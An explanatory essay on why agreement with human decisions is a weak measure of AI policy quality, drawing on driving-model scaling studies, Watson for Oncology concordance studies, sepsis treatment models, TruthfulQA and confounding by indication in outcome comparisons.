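The best evidence for agreement scores comes from the driverless-car company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of one design, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. As the computing power used for training increased, the models' loss on held-out recordings fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of computing power cut the reducible part of the loss by about the same proportion.

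Baniodeh and colleagues then briefly trained the models to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulations, in which some other road users could react. The number of failed simulations also fell roughly as a power law. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, and that earlier studies found otherwise because they compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective at once.

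The way failures were counted weakens this as evidence about safety. A simulation counted as a failure if the policy caused a collision, or if it progressed much more or much less than the human driver had. The closed-loop measure is therefore partly another measure of agreement, and a policy could improve on it just by keeping closer to the human's pace. Because the count combines all three kinds of failure, the overall trend doesn't show how much collisions fell.

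Jeon and colleagues counted collisions and departures from the road separately. Both became rarer as their cloned policy trained on more scenes, so the benefit of scale is not just an effect of how Waymo defined failure. The gains levelled off, however. A policy trained by trial and error on at most 10,000 scenes collided far less often than the cloned policy and covered 99% of the distance to its goals. A policy could evidently learn to drive well in this simulator without learning to match human actions, though the simulator excluded scenes with traffic lights.

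In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) report less encouraging results about scale. They trained one design on between 10,000 and 4 million demonstrations. Path error followed a power law, falling by about 35% with each tenfold increase in data, but closed-loop scores did not follow one. Safety improved quickly at first, but its gains began to slow somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, and obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once a policy is fairly close to the human path, getting closer makes little difference to safety in most scenes.

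They tested only 100 scenes in closed loop, under conditions that differed from those of the open-loop test. The conflict with Waymo's results is also smaller than it seems, because gains shrink under a power law too. Both studies found that, among policies of the same design, those that predicted human driving better generally drove better.

This is compatible with path error being an unreliable guide to safety across designs. More data and a larger network tend to reduce many kinds of mistake at once, so within one design a lower loss usually comes with fewer dangerous mistakes. A change of design can reduce harmless differences from the human while leaving the dangerous ones, or the reverse. PDM-Hybrid, for instance, matched the human's path better only in a part of the plan that the car never used. The robot experiments showed the same pattern. Lower error was closely linked to success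 among 50 policies of one architecture, but the ranking was reversed between different families.

An engineer can therefore take a large drop in loss as a sign that a new version of the same policy probably drives better, but can't tell from the loss how often that version will cause serious harm. Waymo's fitted curve for failures includes a constant that more computing power would not remove.

### When the recorded path is one of several good answers

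A single recorded path is least suitable as a standard in rare scenes, where safety matters most. Suppose a scooter falls over in front of a car and the human driver swerves two metres to the left. A plan that swerves two metres to the right may be just as safe, but it is four metres from the recorded path. A plan that drives straight into the scooter is only two metres from the recorded path, so it has a lower path error than the swerve to the right.

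*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset built to address this problem. It contains 4,021 20-second segments showing situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. For the moment when the driver has to make a decision, an existing model generated up to 64 possible paths. Trained raters chose three, including at least one good one, and scored each from 0 to 10. They started at 10 and deducted two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, one point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, and more if several problems occurred together.

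A policy's plan then receives the score of a rated path if it stays close enough to that path, and a lower score the further away it moves. At higher speeds, "close enough" means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, with wider limits after five. The policy keeps the highest of its scores against the three paths, so it doesn't lose points for choosing a good alternative to the recorded drive.

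Across 19 systems submitted to the public leaderboard, those with a lower path error tended to have better ratings, but the link was rough. WayNet had one of the lowest path errors but was rated well below most other systems. HMVLM had a higher path error than many systems but was rated near the top. Path error would therefore have been a poor way to choose among these systems for unusual situations.

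The raters scored paths generated by a model, so their ratings do not measure how good the recorded drives were. Some of the recordings also came from Waymo's autonomous driving, so a path close to the recorded one was not always close to a human's. This dataset therefore does not show that human drivers chose badly, or that the policies with the best ratings drove better than people.

The rating still measures agreement, but with three rated paths instead of one recorded path. A good plan gets a low score if it resembles none of the three, and no plan can score below 4, so a harmless departure and a disastrous one may get the same low score. The deductions are also small. A path whose only fault is one safety problem would normally keep 8 points, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Since the policy never drives, the test can't show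 whether it would recover from its own errors.

### Ordinary turns

Such errors are enough to make current systems fail at routine turns at junctions. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six released driving models on 269 turns from three simulators that recreate real streets from recordings. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores, and 86–95% of the turns they planned from recorded situations passed a strict version of NAVSIM's rules. The same four models passed only 9–68% of the turns when they drove in the simulators, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rules were more relaxed. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100%.

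NAVSIM judges plans by rules rather than by their resemblance to a human path, but every plan began at or near a place that the human driver had reached. The starting position mattered for one model, garage. On turns in the AlpaSim simulator, its plans strayed more than half a metre to either side of the human path in 2–3% of frames when it started from the human's positions, and in 12% when it started from positions it had reached by itself.

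Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles, and the most common failure was leaving the road. To find out why, Gao and colleagues started the same turn from eight slightly different positions, angles and speeds. On many turns, a model passed from some starts and failed from others. Ten metres before the junction, the car's heading was usually almost the same in the successful and failed runs, but inside the junction the headings drifted apart.

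They then changed the heading directly, by rotating the car 4 degrees as it entered the junction. When the rotation was towards the side on which a model was vulnerable, it made the three models fail between 18% and 32% of the turns they had previously passed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect. Conversely, correcting each plan for the car's heading error fixed 36 of 71 failed turns. Rotating the plans by the same angles in a random direction fixed only 3, so the improvement depended on the direction of the correction.

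The pass rates depend heavily on the simulator and are not estimates of performance on real roads. One model passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another, and models tended to do best in the simulator their developers had used. Overall closed-loop scores can also mislead. In HUGSIM, one of the three simulators, many scenarios add scripted vehicles, some of which steer towards the car. A replay of the human drive scored 0.88 out of 1 without these vehicles and 0.15 with them, because the replay could not react to them. A policy that matched the recorded path perfectly would score just as badly.

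Training on the policy's own mistakes helped, as the theory behind DAgger predicts. Gao and colleagues took an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in AlpaSim. Training on recorded drives raised this to 51%, and further training on situations the model reached while driving raised it to 76%. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three simulators. The improved model still failed about a quarter of the turns in AlpaSim, while the recorded human drives passed all of them.

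## Can agreement reveal human mistakes and rare dangers?

An agreement rate alone can't reveal human mistakes or rare dangers, because copying a demonstrator's mistake raises the rate and a dangerous choice in a rare emergency barely lowers it.

### Four cases behind one number

Every decision that a tester compares belongs to one of four cases.

| | Policy's action is safe | Policy's action is harmful |
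|---|---|---|
| Same as the human's | Ordinary success | Copied mistake |
| Different from the human's | Harmless alternative or improvement | New danger |

The agreement rate is the share of decisions in which the policy chooses the same action as the human. Copied mistakes therefore count as successes, and an improvement on the human's choice lowers the rate as much as a new danger does. To find out which actions are safe, someone has to judge the actions themselves.

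In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (2021), Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues compared the treatments that doctors at a Bangkok hospital had given to cancer patients with the options that IBM's Watson for Oncology program recommended for the same patients. The two were identical in 166 of 313 pairs. For the other 147, a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists judged both treatments without knowing which was Watson's.

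| Panel's verdict | Differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Watson's treatment was better | 37 |
| Both were equally acceptable | 21 |
| The doctor's treatment was better | 61 |
| Neither was acceptable | 28 |

The 53% match rate counts all 147 disagreements as failures, although Watson's treatment was at least as good as the doctor's in 58 of them. It also doesn't show that the panel found Watson's treatment unacceptable in 75 of the 147.

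The panel never reviewed the 166 identical pairs, but the paper includes them all in its finding that 70% of Watson's options were identical or acceptable alternatives to the doctors' treatments. That is generous, since the panel rejected the doctor's own treatment in 47 of the 147 pairs it did review. For one patient with rectal cancer, it considered both treatments out of date. Some of the identical treatments may also have been out of date. However, the panel used "unacceptable" to mean contrary to the hospital's practice, which may have changed since the patients were treated, so a rejected treatment was not necessarily harmful.

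### Fifty emergencies in ten thousand decisions

The agreement rate can be badly misleading when danger is rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 recorded decisions are emergencies, and that people handled all of them correctly. Policy A matches people in every emergency but makes a different, harmless choice in 300 routine decisions, so its agreement rate is 97%. Policy B matches people in every routine decision but does the wrong thing in 40 emergencies, and its agreement rate is 99.6%.

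| Policy | Harmless differences | Emergencies missed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0 of 50 | 97.0% |
| B | 0 | 40 of 50 | 99.6% |

B scores higher even though it fails in four out of five emergencies. Its score means that harmful disagreements make up at most 0.4% of these decisions. But emergencies make up only 0.5%, so B can fail in most of them without exceeding this limit. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help. With a million decisions, B would still score about 99.6% and A about 97.0%, and the tester would only become more confident in the wrong ranking.

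Suppose the tester instead wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a policy misses fewer than 1% of emergencies. If the true miss rate were 1%, the probability of handling n independent emergencies without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 300. The policy therefore has to handle about 300 emergencies without a miss. If one in every 200 decisions is an emergency, the test takes about 60,000 decisions. If the policy misses one emergency during the test, the tester needs about 475 emergencies in total, or 95,000 decisions.

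A good policy can easily fail this test. One that misses half a percent of emergencies meets the standard, but has only a 22% chance of handling 300 of them without a miss. Testers can save effort by picking emergencies out of the records or staging them in scenario tests, as long as they know which emergencies to look for. They also need to know the right response, because if they only compare the policy with what the human did, a policy that copies a wrong response passes.

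### Watson for Oncology

In one well-documented case, IBM used agreement as evidence of the quality of its program Watson for Oncology. IBM developed the program with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, and sold it to hospitals around the world. It sorts a patient's possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Many studies compared its lists with the decisions of tumour boards, groups of specialists who plan a patient's treatment together.

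*Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) reported the best-known result, 93% agreement between Watson and the tumour board on 638 breast cancers at a hospital in Bengaluru. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, pointed out that this figure depends on two choices in the study's design. One was to count a match if the board's treatment appeared on either of Watson's first two lists. Counted this way, agreement was 73% at the first comparison, but the board had chosen a treatment Watson listed as "recommended" in only 46% of cases.

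The other choice was to let the board reconsider only the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson. The board had a reason to reconsider, since some treatments had become available after its original decisions. The agreement rate rose from 73% to 93%, but it could not have fallen, because only the disagreements were open to change.

The counting rule also made a large difference in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021), which pooled 1,738 cases from seven studies. Agreement was 84% when counting both lists, but 55% when counting "recommended" alone. Agreement also varied between hospitals. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023), a review of 31 studies of such systems, cites rates for Watson in colorectal cancer from 48.9% to 91%.

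Some of this variation reflects local custom. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found 54.5% agreement for 235 stomach cancer patients in Qingdao, China. Of these patients, 55 received a drug combination used in China that Watson did not offer. Adding it to Watson's list would have raised agreement to 77.9% without changing anyone's treatment. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) describes a Danish pilot in which only about 30% of Watson's recommendations for 31 test patients matched local best practice. The Danish doctors thought this was partly because Watson relied on American guidelines and studies.

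Internal IBM presentations from 2017 made the program look much worse than its agreement rates did. According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label warns against giving it to patients with severe bleeding.

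Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that it believed this recommendation came from system testing and did not concern a real patient. The presentations are evidence that Watson gave dangerous advice, but they did not mention any harm to patients. A recommendation like this would still count as just one mismatch among hundreds in an agreement study.

According to the presentations, Watson's training was to blame. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had taught the program which treatments to recommend, using "synthetic" cases they had invented. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the synthetic cases by saying that treatment standards change quickly and historical records may not reflect the newest ones. That is a fair objection to learning from old records, but using synthetic cases made Watson's advice depend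 on the preferences of very few demonstrators.

Andrew Norden, the IBM executive who gave the presentations, also warned in one of them that the company's agreement studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Norden co-authored the Bengaluru study. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, he had said that an earlier figure of 90% validated the system as useful, although the study was not designed to show whether Watson or the doctors were right.

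The Bengaluru study and the meta-analysis didn't measure what happened to patients, but Tian and colleagues did. They found that patients survived for an average of 30.0 months if their treatment was on Watson's first two lists and 16.4 months if it wasn't. This is weak evidence for the outcome claim, not the likeness claim. Early-stage cancer (stage I or II) was more common among patients whose treatment matched (21%) than among the others (8%). A difference in survival remained after the researchers adjusted for stage, but the groups may have differed in other ways too.

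One study even used agreement with Watson to measure whether Watson improved doctors' decisions. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, showed breast cancer cases to oncologists who specialised in other cancers. These doctors chose a treatment from Watson's first two lists 75.5% of the time without help and 95.3% of the time after seeing Watson's advice. The paper concludes that Watson improved their decisions, but the standard was Watson's own lists, so switching to a bad treatment that Watson recommended would have counted as an improvement.

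### Advice that is weakest where doctors need it most

A policy can agree with doctors on most decisions, appear to do better than them on average, and still give poor advice in difficult cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* tested a sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients not used in training. The model's advice matched the doctors' decisions 67.6% of the time for fluids and 90.5% for vasopressors. The researchers estimated that following the model's advice would have scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' treatment, on a measure that combined survival with changes in the severity of illness.

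The advantage disappeared for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. For them, the advice scored an estimated 1.43 points lower than the doctors' decisions. That gap could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.21 to 1.83, but the drop in the advice's advantage compared with other patients was statistically significant. The researchers found a similar drop in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, but not in those with the highest scores for severity of illness. The difficulty may have come from conflicting information rather than severe illness.

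The researchers then asked 228 American intensive-care doctors to choose treatments in six complex cases based on real patients. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case without seeing the model's advice. A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating.

| How the decisions were made | Optimal choices |
|---|---|
| Doctors without advice | 47.1% |
| Doctors shown one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
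| Always following that recommendation (estimate) | 31.8% |

A policy that matched every unaided doctor in these cases would have had 100% agreement and made a suboptimal choice more than half the time.

The doctors who saw a recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. They often adapted it, for example by keeping the fluid plan and changing the vasopressors. When the recommendation was poor, treatments that differed from it by one step were optimal much more often than treatments that differed by more. The improvement over unaided doctors could be due to chance (p = 0.077), so the experiment is better evidence that doctors can compensate for bad advice than that the advice helped them.

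But the doctors didn't always compensate. They chose exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time when they saw it and 8.0% of the time when they didn't, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. So how often doctors follow a system's advice is not a reliable measure of how good it is.

### When experts disagree with one another

The unaided doctors in that experiment chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case, out of 14 to 16 options. Cancer specialists differ too, although sepsis is an extreme example. In the study by McNamara and colleagues, one breast cancer specialist chose hormone therapy for a 57-year-old woman and another chose chemotherapy.

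Experts also change their minds. When the tumour board in Bengaluru looked again at the disputed cases, Watson's agreement with it rose by 20 percentage points, so the board must have changed its recommendation for at least a fifth of its patients. New treatments explain some of these changes, but Watson's score still depended on when the board decided.

Disagreement between experts limits how often a policy can match them. In the earlier fluid example, no policy that saw only the recorded information could match the doctors more than 80% of the time. A score near that limit could therefore be excellent, and a score well above it would suggest the tester had counted several different treatments as matches.

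Testers can allow for this ceiling by comparing the policy's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another, but the score still doesn't measure safety. Two experts may differ in 30% of cases because they prefer different drugs that work equally well. A policy could differ from them just as often, and some of its choices could be fatal.

Agreement also becomes less informative if doctors see the policy's advice before they decide. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for patients with sepsis. Showing them an AI's suggestion shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour. In a hospital that already uses such a system, some of the recorded agreement may come from doctors following its advice.

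### Copied errors in language models

Copied mistakes are easiest to see in language models, because anyone can check many of their answers. These models first learn to predict text that people have written, which amounts to behavioural cloning of the writers. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested such models with 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but unhelpful. The largest version repeated the superstition that you get seven years of bad luck.

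The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Lin and colleagues suggest this happens because the false answers are common in the training text, so a model that imitates the text better is more likely to repeat them. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions, which supports this explanation.

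These scores exaggerate how often the models were wrong in ordinary use. More than half of the questions came from a set from which the researchers had removed those that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. But the mechanism matters for any check based on agreement, because better imitation raises agreement and can also make the answers worse.

Lin and colleagues recommended training models to do something other than imitate web text. Newer models that added other methods did better on the test but remained well below the human score. One of them, InstructGPT, learned from people's ratings of its answers. Developers now routinely add training of this kind, and also give models rewards for solutions that a program can check, so the 2021 scores are no guide to current models. Ratings can still pass on human mistakes, because a model is rewarded for repeating a misconception that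 its raters share.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Agreement checks are most useful when someone reads the disagreements instead of only counting them. In the example of the 50 emergencies, a reviewer would find that all 40 of policy B's mismatches were failures to handle an emergency and that none of policy A's 300 were mistakes. After reading these 340 decisions, the reviewer would rank A above B, the reverse of their ranking by agreement rate.

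Reviewers can start with the cases where disagreements cluster. McNamara and colleagues found that 7 of their 88 breast cancer cases accounted for 59% of the specialists' disagreements with Watson. For an 85-year-old woman whose cancer had spread to five lymph nodes, Watson recommended hormone therapy, while all three specialists chose chemotherapy. The specialists did not change their choices in these seven cases after seeing Watson's advice. McNamara and colleagues suggest that either Watson needed more training on such patients or the hospital had its own biases.

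Reviewing disagreements can therefore expose human mistakes as well as the policy's. In the Bangkok study, the panel found at least one of the two treatments unacceptable in 94 of the 147 differing pairs, and in 19 of these only the doctor's treatment was unacceptable. A system that never disagrees with its users can't reveal their mistakes. A Dutch company working with IBM told STAT it had no interest in concordance and wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking".

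A sudden change in the agreement rate is also worth investigating. Suppose a policy normally matches hospital staff in 97% of 1,000 independent decisions a week. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 45 mismatches, so 60 in one week would suggest that something has changed. If nobody has altered the policy, the cause may be a different mix of patients, a faulty sensor or a new treatment guideline. If it is a new guideline, the staff may have improved and the policy may be out of date.

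This alarm would probably miss policy B, which would produce only about four mismatches a week, so someone would have to read each one. The alarm also misses mistakes that the policy and the staff both make, because these count as agreement. To find those, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the decisions on which the policy and the staff agreed. If 2% of those decisions were harmful, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful decision.

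## Why do patients treated as the algorithm advised seem to do better?

Patients whose treatment happened to match an algorithm's advice often do better because they were less ill to begin with. Doctors don't choose treatments at random, so these patients can differ from others before anyone treats them. Comparing the two groups' outcomes takes deaths into account, which an agreement rate doesn't, but the initial difference can be large enough to make a harmful policy look better than a good one.

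### When the reason for a drug also predicts the outcome

The problem is familiar from drug epidemiology, which uses medical records to study how medicines affect large groups of people. Insulin, for example, may appear to cause heart attacks. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that doctors often prescribe it in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. Antidepressants can also appear to cause suicide, because severe depression makes both antidepressant use and suicide more likely.

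A doctor's reason for giving a treatment is called its indication, so this bias is called confounding by indication. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* reviewed 117 articles, of which 38 mentioned confounding by indication, more than mentioned any other type of confounding.

The bias can be large. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a preliminary analysis of Finnish men in which those who took diuretics, drugs that make the body shed water, had 2.61 times the risk of dying of prostate cancer. The link was strongest (3.17 times) in men who had taken low doses for a year or less before the end of follow-up. This pattern is easier to explain if doctors were prescribing the drugs to men who were already dying than if the drugs were causing the deaths.

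A causal graph of the problem needs only three arrows:

- severity → treatment
- severity → death
- treatment → death

The last arrow is the effect of the treatment. A simple comparison of treated and untreated patients mixes this effect with the effect of severity. If being sicker raises the treated patients' risk of death by more than the treatment lowers it, a treatment that saves lives will appear to raise it. A randomised trial avoids this by removing the arrow from severity to treatment.

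Patients are concordant when the treatment their doctor gave matches what the policy would have advised. Severity of illness usually influences both the treatment and the advice, so concordant patients can be healthier or sicker than the rest to begin with, even if no doctor ever saw the policy's advice.

### A harmful policy with the best results

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill. A certain drug makes no difference to the mildly ill, 5% of whom die with or without it, but it lowers the death rate among the severely ill from 50% to 40%. Doctors give the drug to 10% of the mildly ill and 90% of the severely ill, and 460 patients die in total.

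For a policy of never giving the drug, the concordant patients are the 900 mildly ill and 100 severely ill who didn't receive it. Of these, 45 of the mildly ill and 50 of the severely ill die, or 9.5% overall. The discordant patients are the 100 mildly ill and 900 severely ill who did receive the drug. Of these, 5 of the mildly ill and 360 of the severely ill die, or 36.5% overall. The policy therefore seems to cut mortality by almost three-quarters. But if the doctors adopted it, 500 of the severely ill would die instead of 410, and total deaths would rise to 550.

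| Policy | Mortality, concordant | Mortality, discordant | Deaths if doctors followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 9.5% | 36.5% | 550 |
| Treat only the severely ill | 22.5% | 27.5% | 450 |
| Treat everyone | 36.5% | 9.5% | 450 |

The only harmful policy in the table has by far the largest apparent benefit. The drug does not harm the mildly ill in this example, so treating everyone would prevent as many deaths as treating only the severely ill, even though treating everyone looks disastrous.

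Differences in the mix of patients produce the misleading figures. The mildly ill make up 90% of the concordant patients for "never treat" but only 10% for "treat everyone". For "treat only the severely ill", they make up half of both the concordant and the discordant groups. That policy's five-point advantage is therefore a fair result, the average of a ten-point benefit for the severely ill and none for the mildly ill. But a researcher who saw only the mortality figures could not tell that this comparison was fair and the other two were not.

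Splitting the patients by severity reveals the harm done by never treating:

| | Concordant with "never treat" | Discordant |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 5% of 900 die | 5% of 100 die |
| Severely ill | 50% of 100 die | 40% of 900 die |

Within each level of severity, the policy has no advantage, and among the severely ill its concordant patients die more often.

### Reasons missing from the records

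That split was possible only because the records showed how ill each patient was. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* distinguishes confounding by indication from unmeasured confounding, which arises when the data omit a relevant factor or measure it badly. A study can have either problem without the other. Severity can cause confounding by indication even when the records measure it accurately. A patient's income may be missing from the records and affect both treatment and survival, even though it isn't a medical reason to prescribe a drug.

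The hardest case is when nobody recorded the reason for treatment. According to *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, insurance and billing data may contain little or no information about why a doctor prescribed a drug or how severe the disease was. Clinical records may also omit the reason, or contain it only in free text that researchers can't access.

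Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, give an example from sepsis. Electronic records don't capture all the fluid that patients lose, so a system that relies on the records might advise more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. If the doctor withholds the fluid, the patient counts as treated against the algorithm's advice, for a good reason that the researcher can't see. Such missing facts can also mislead a policy that copies doctors.

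Taking severity into account may not remove the bias if the record of it is only partly accurate. Suppose that in the example above, the hospital's severity score puts 80% of patients in the right group, while the doctors can tell exactly who is severely ill. Among patients scored as severe, 18.8% of the untreated die, compared with 39.1% of the treated. Among those scored as mild, the figures are 6.2% and 29.2%. Never treating now appears better in both groups, although it would still cause 90 extra deaths.

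### Lowest mortality where the doses matched

Two well-known sepsis studies used a more detailed version of the concordance comparison. They plotted patients' mortality against the difference between the dose doctors gave and the dose the policy advised. A U-shaped curve with the lowest mortality where the difference is zero seems to show that the advised dose is best.

In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) used the records of 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. They trained two policies to choose doses of fluid and vasopressors every four hours. For each four-hour period, they compared the advised dose with the actual one and noted whether the patient later died in hospital. They took the low mortality when the two doses matched as "indicating the validity of the learned policy".

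One policy's curve did not fit the pattern, because mortality fell as the difference between the recommended and actual fluid doses grew. Raghu and colleagues concluded that this policy had learned less about fluids. They therefore used the curve to judge which policy was better, as well as to illustrate their results.

The following year, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the best-known system of this kind in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The AI Clinician uses 48 measurements to assign a patient to one of 750 states, then advises one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The researchers developed it on 17,083 admissions from the Boston database and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. On average, it advised more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave.

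In the test hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to what the algorithm advised. It rose the further doses were above or below the advice, for both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues said the system would need clinical trials, but they presented this pattern as further validation.

Doctors' vasopressor doses were very close to the AI Clinician's advice 58% of the time. Most of that agreement must have come from periods when doctors gave no vasopressor and the system advised none. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the system's advice, so the given and advised doses were both zero at least 53% of the time (100 − 17 − 30). Patients who don't need a drug to hold up their blood pressure are generally less ill, so we would expect lower mortality among them whether or not the advice was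 good.

A U-shaped curve can appear even if the dose has no effect. Suppose 1,200 stable patients receive no vasopressor, the policy advises none, and 5% die. Another 900 patients are very ill, and the policy advises a medium dose for them. Doctors give 300 of them a low dose, 300 a medium dose and 300 a high dose, and 40% of each group die.

| Dose compared with the advice | Patients | Mortality |
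|---|---|---|
| Lower | 300 very ill | 40% |
| As advised | 1,200 stable and 300 very ill | 12% |
| Higher | 300 very ill | 40% |

Mortality plotted against the difference between the given and advised doses forms a U, with its lowest point where the doses match. This is because the difference can be large only if the doctor or the policy chose a substantial dose, which normally happens when a patient is very ill. Stable patients mostly have differences near zero, which lowers the mortality there.

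### The same curve for a random policy

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed that this problem occurs in real data. They used 19,275 patients with sepsis from the Boston database and the same kind of fluid and vasopressor choices. Their test had four steps:

1. They trained a policy with reinforcement learning and plotted mortality against the difference between its doses and the doctors' doses. Mortality was lowest at a difference of zero, which seemed to support the policy.
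2. They made the same plot for a policy that chose a treatment at random for every patient.
3. They made it again for a policy that never gave any treatment.
4. They laid the curves over one another. All three policies produced the same U-shaped pattern, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable.

Choosing doses at random is a bad way to treat sepsis. If a random policy does as well on the test as the learned policy, passing the test is not evidence that the learned policy is good.

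The result for the never-treat policy is the easiest to explain. The policy always advises a dose of zero, so the difference between the doctor's dose and the advised dose is the doctor's dose itself. The curve shows that patients who received more of a drug died more often, as expected when doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. This policy can produce only one side of the U because doses cannot be negative.

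The random policy gives a similar curve partly because of how the researchers grouped the doses. For each drug, one option was no dose, and the other four each covered a quarter of the doses doctors had given. Most doses were small and a few were very large, so the typical doses in all but the top group were close to zero on the scale of the graph.

The AI Clinician's fluid options, which its developers defined in the same way, show the effect. They were none, 1–50, 50–180, 180–530 and more than 530 millilitres per four hours. If a very ill patient received 1,500 millilitres and a policy advised any of the four lower options, the patient received at least 970 millilitres more than advised. With the same advice, a patient who received no fluid would be at most 530 millilitres short. A random policy picks one of these four options 80% of the time, so the gap between the given and advised doses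 is usually large for heavily treated patients and small for untreated ones.

Grouping explains only part of the pattern, because this explanation doesn't apply when the policy advises the highest dose. Groups of equal width would not solve the problem. As Gottesman and colleagues point out, nearly all the doses would then fall into the lowest few groups, leaving very little data on the most severely ill patients. They recommend avoiding these plots and asking clinical experts whether the policy's advice makes sense.

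They tested their own policy, not the AI Clinician, so their result doesn't show that the AI Clinician gave bad advice. But it does mean that the U-shaped curve is no longer a reason to believe the advice was good. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, also co-authored this critique, which appeared several months before the AI Clinician paper. They were evidently aware of the problem, but the later paper still used the curve.

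### Little treatment for the sickest patients

Confounding can distort a policy as well as its evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to advise minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway. The records contain almost no similar patients who went untreated. The algorithm therefore associated aggressive treatment with death, without data on how much worse these patients would do if untreated, and favored an option that doctors rarely or never chose.

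A concordance comparison is poorly suited to catching this error. The policy disagrees with doctors about the sickest patients, so their deaths count among the discordant cases. It agrees more often about patients who need little treatment and usually survive. The deaths from which the policy learned to avoid treatment can therefore make avoiding treatment look effective.

Limiting an algorithm's treatment options can create a different error. When Gottesman and colleagues let an algorithm decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, it recommended the tube noticeably more often than doctors used it. The algorithm had learned to identify patients who needed extra care, and the tube was the only extra care it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

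The advice can also depend on arbitrary choices in training. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with a standard clustering algorithm and trained a policy that chose a treatment for each group. They repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time on average. Treatment that matched one policy's advice would therefore often have differed from the advice of another policy trained on the same records.

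### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) raised a related objection to the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Its developers had used a weighting method called importance sampling to estimate the value of several policies from past records. In most of their 500 runs, giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone scored higher than the treatment doctors had actually given. Jeter and colleagues said this "does not pass the smell test", and argued that the evaluation largely ignored difficult cases in which the policy and the doctors disagreed.

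They also tried to recreate the system, using data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, their version advised no treatment during several hours when blood pressure was below the recommended minimum. They suggested that it had learned to avoid treatments associated with death, much like the policies Gottesman and colleagues described.

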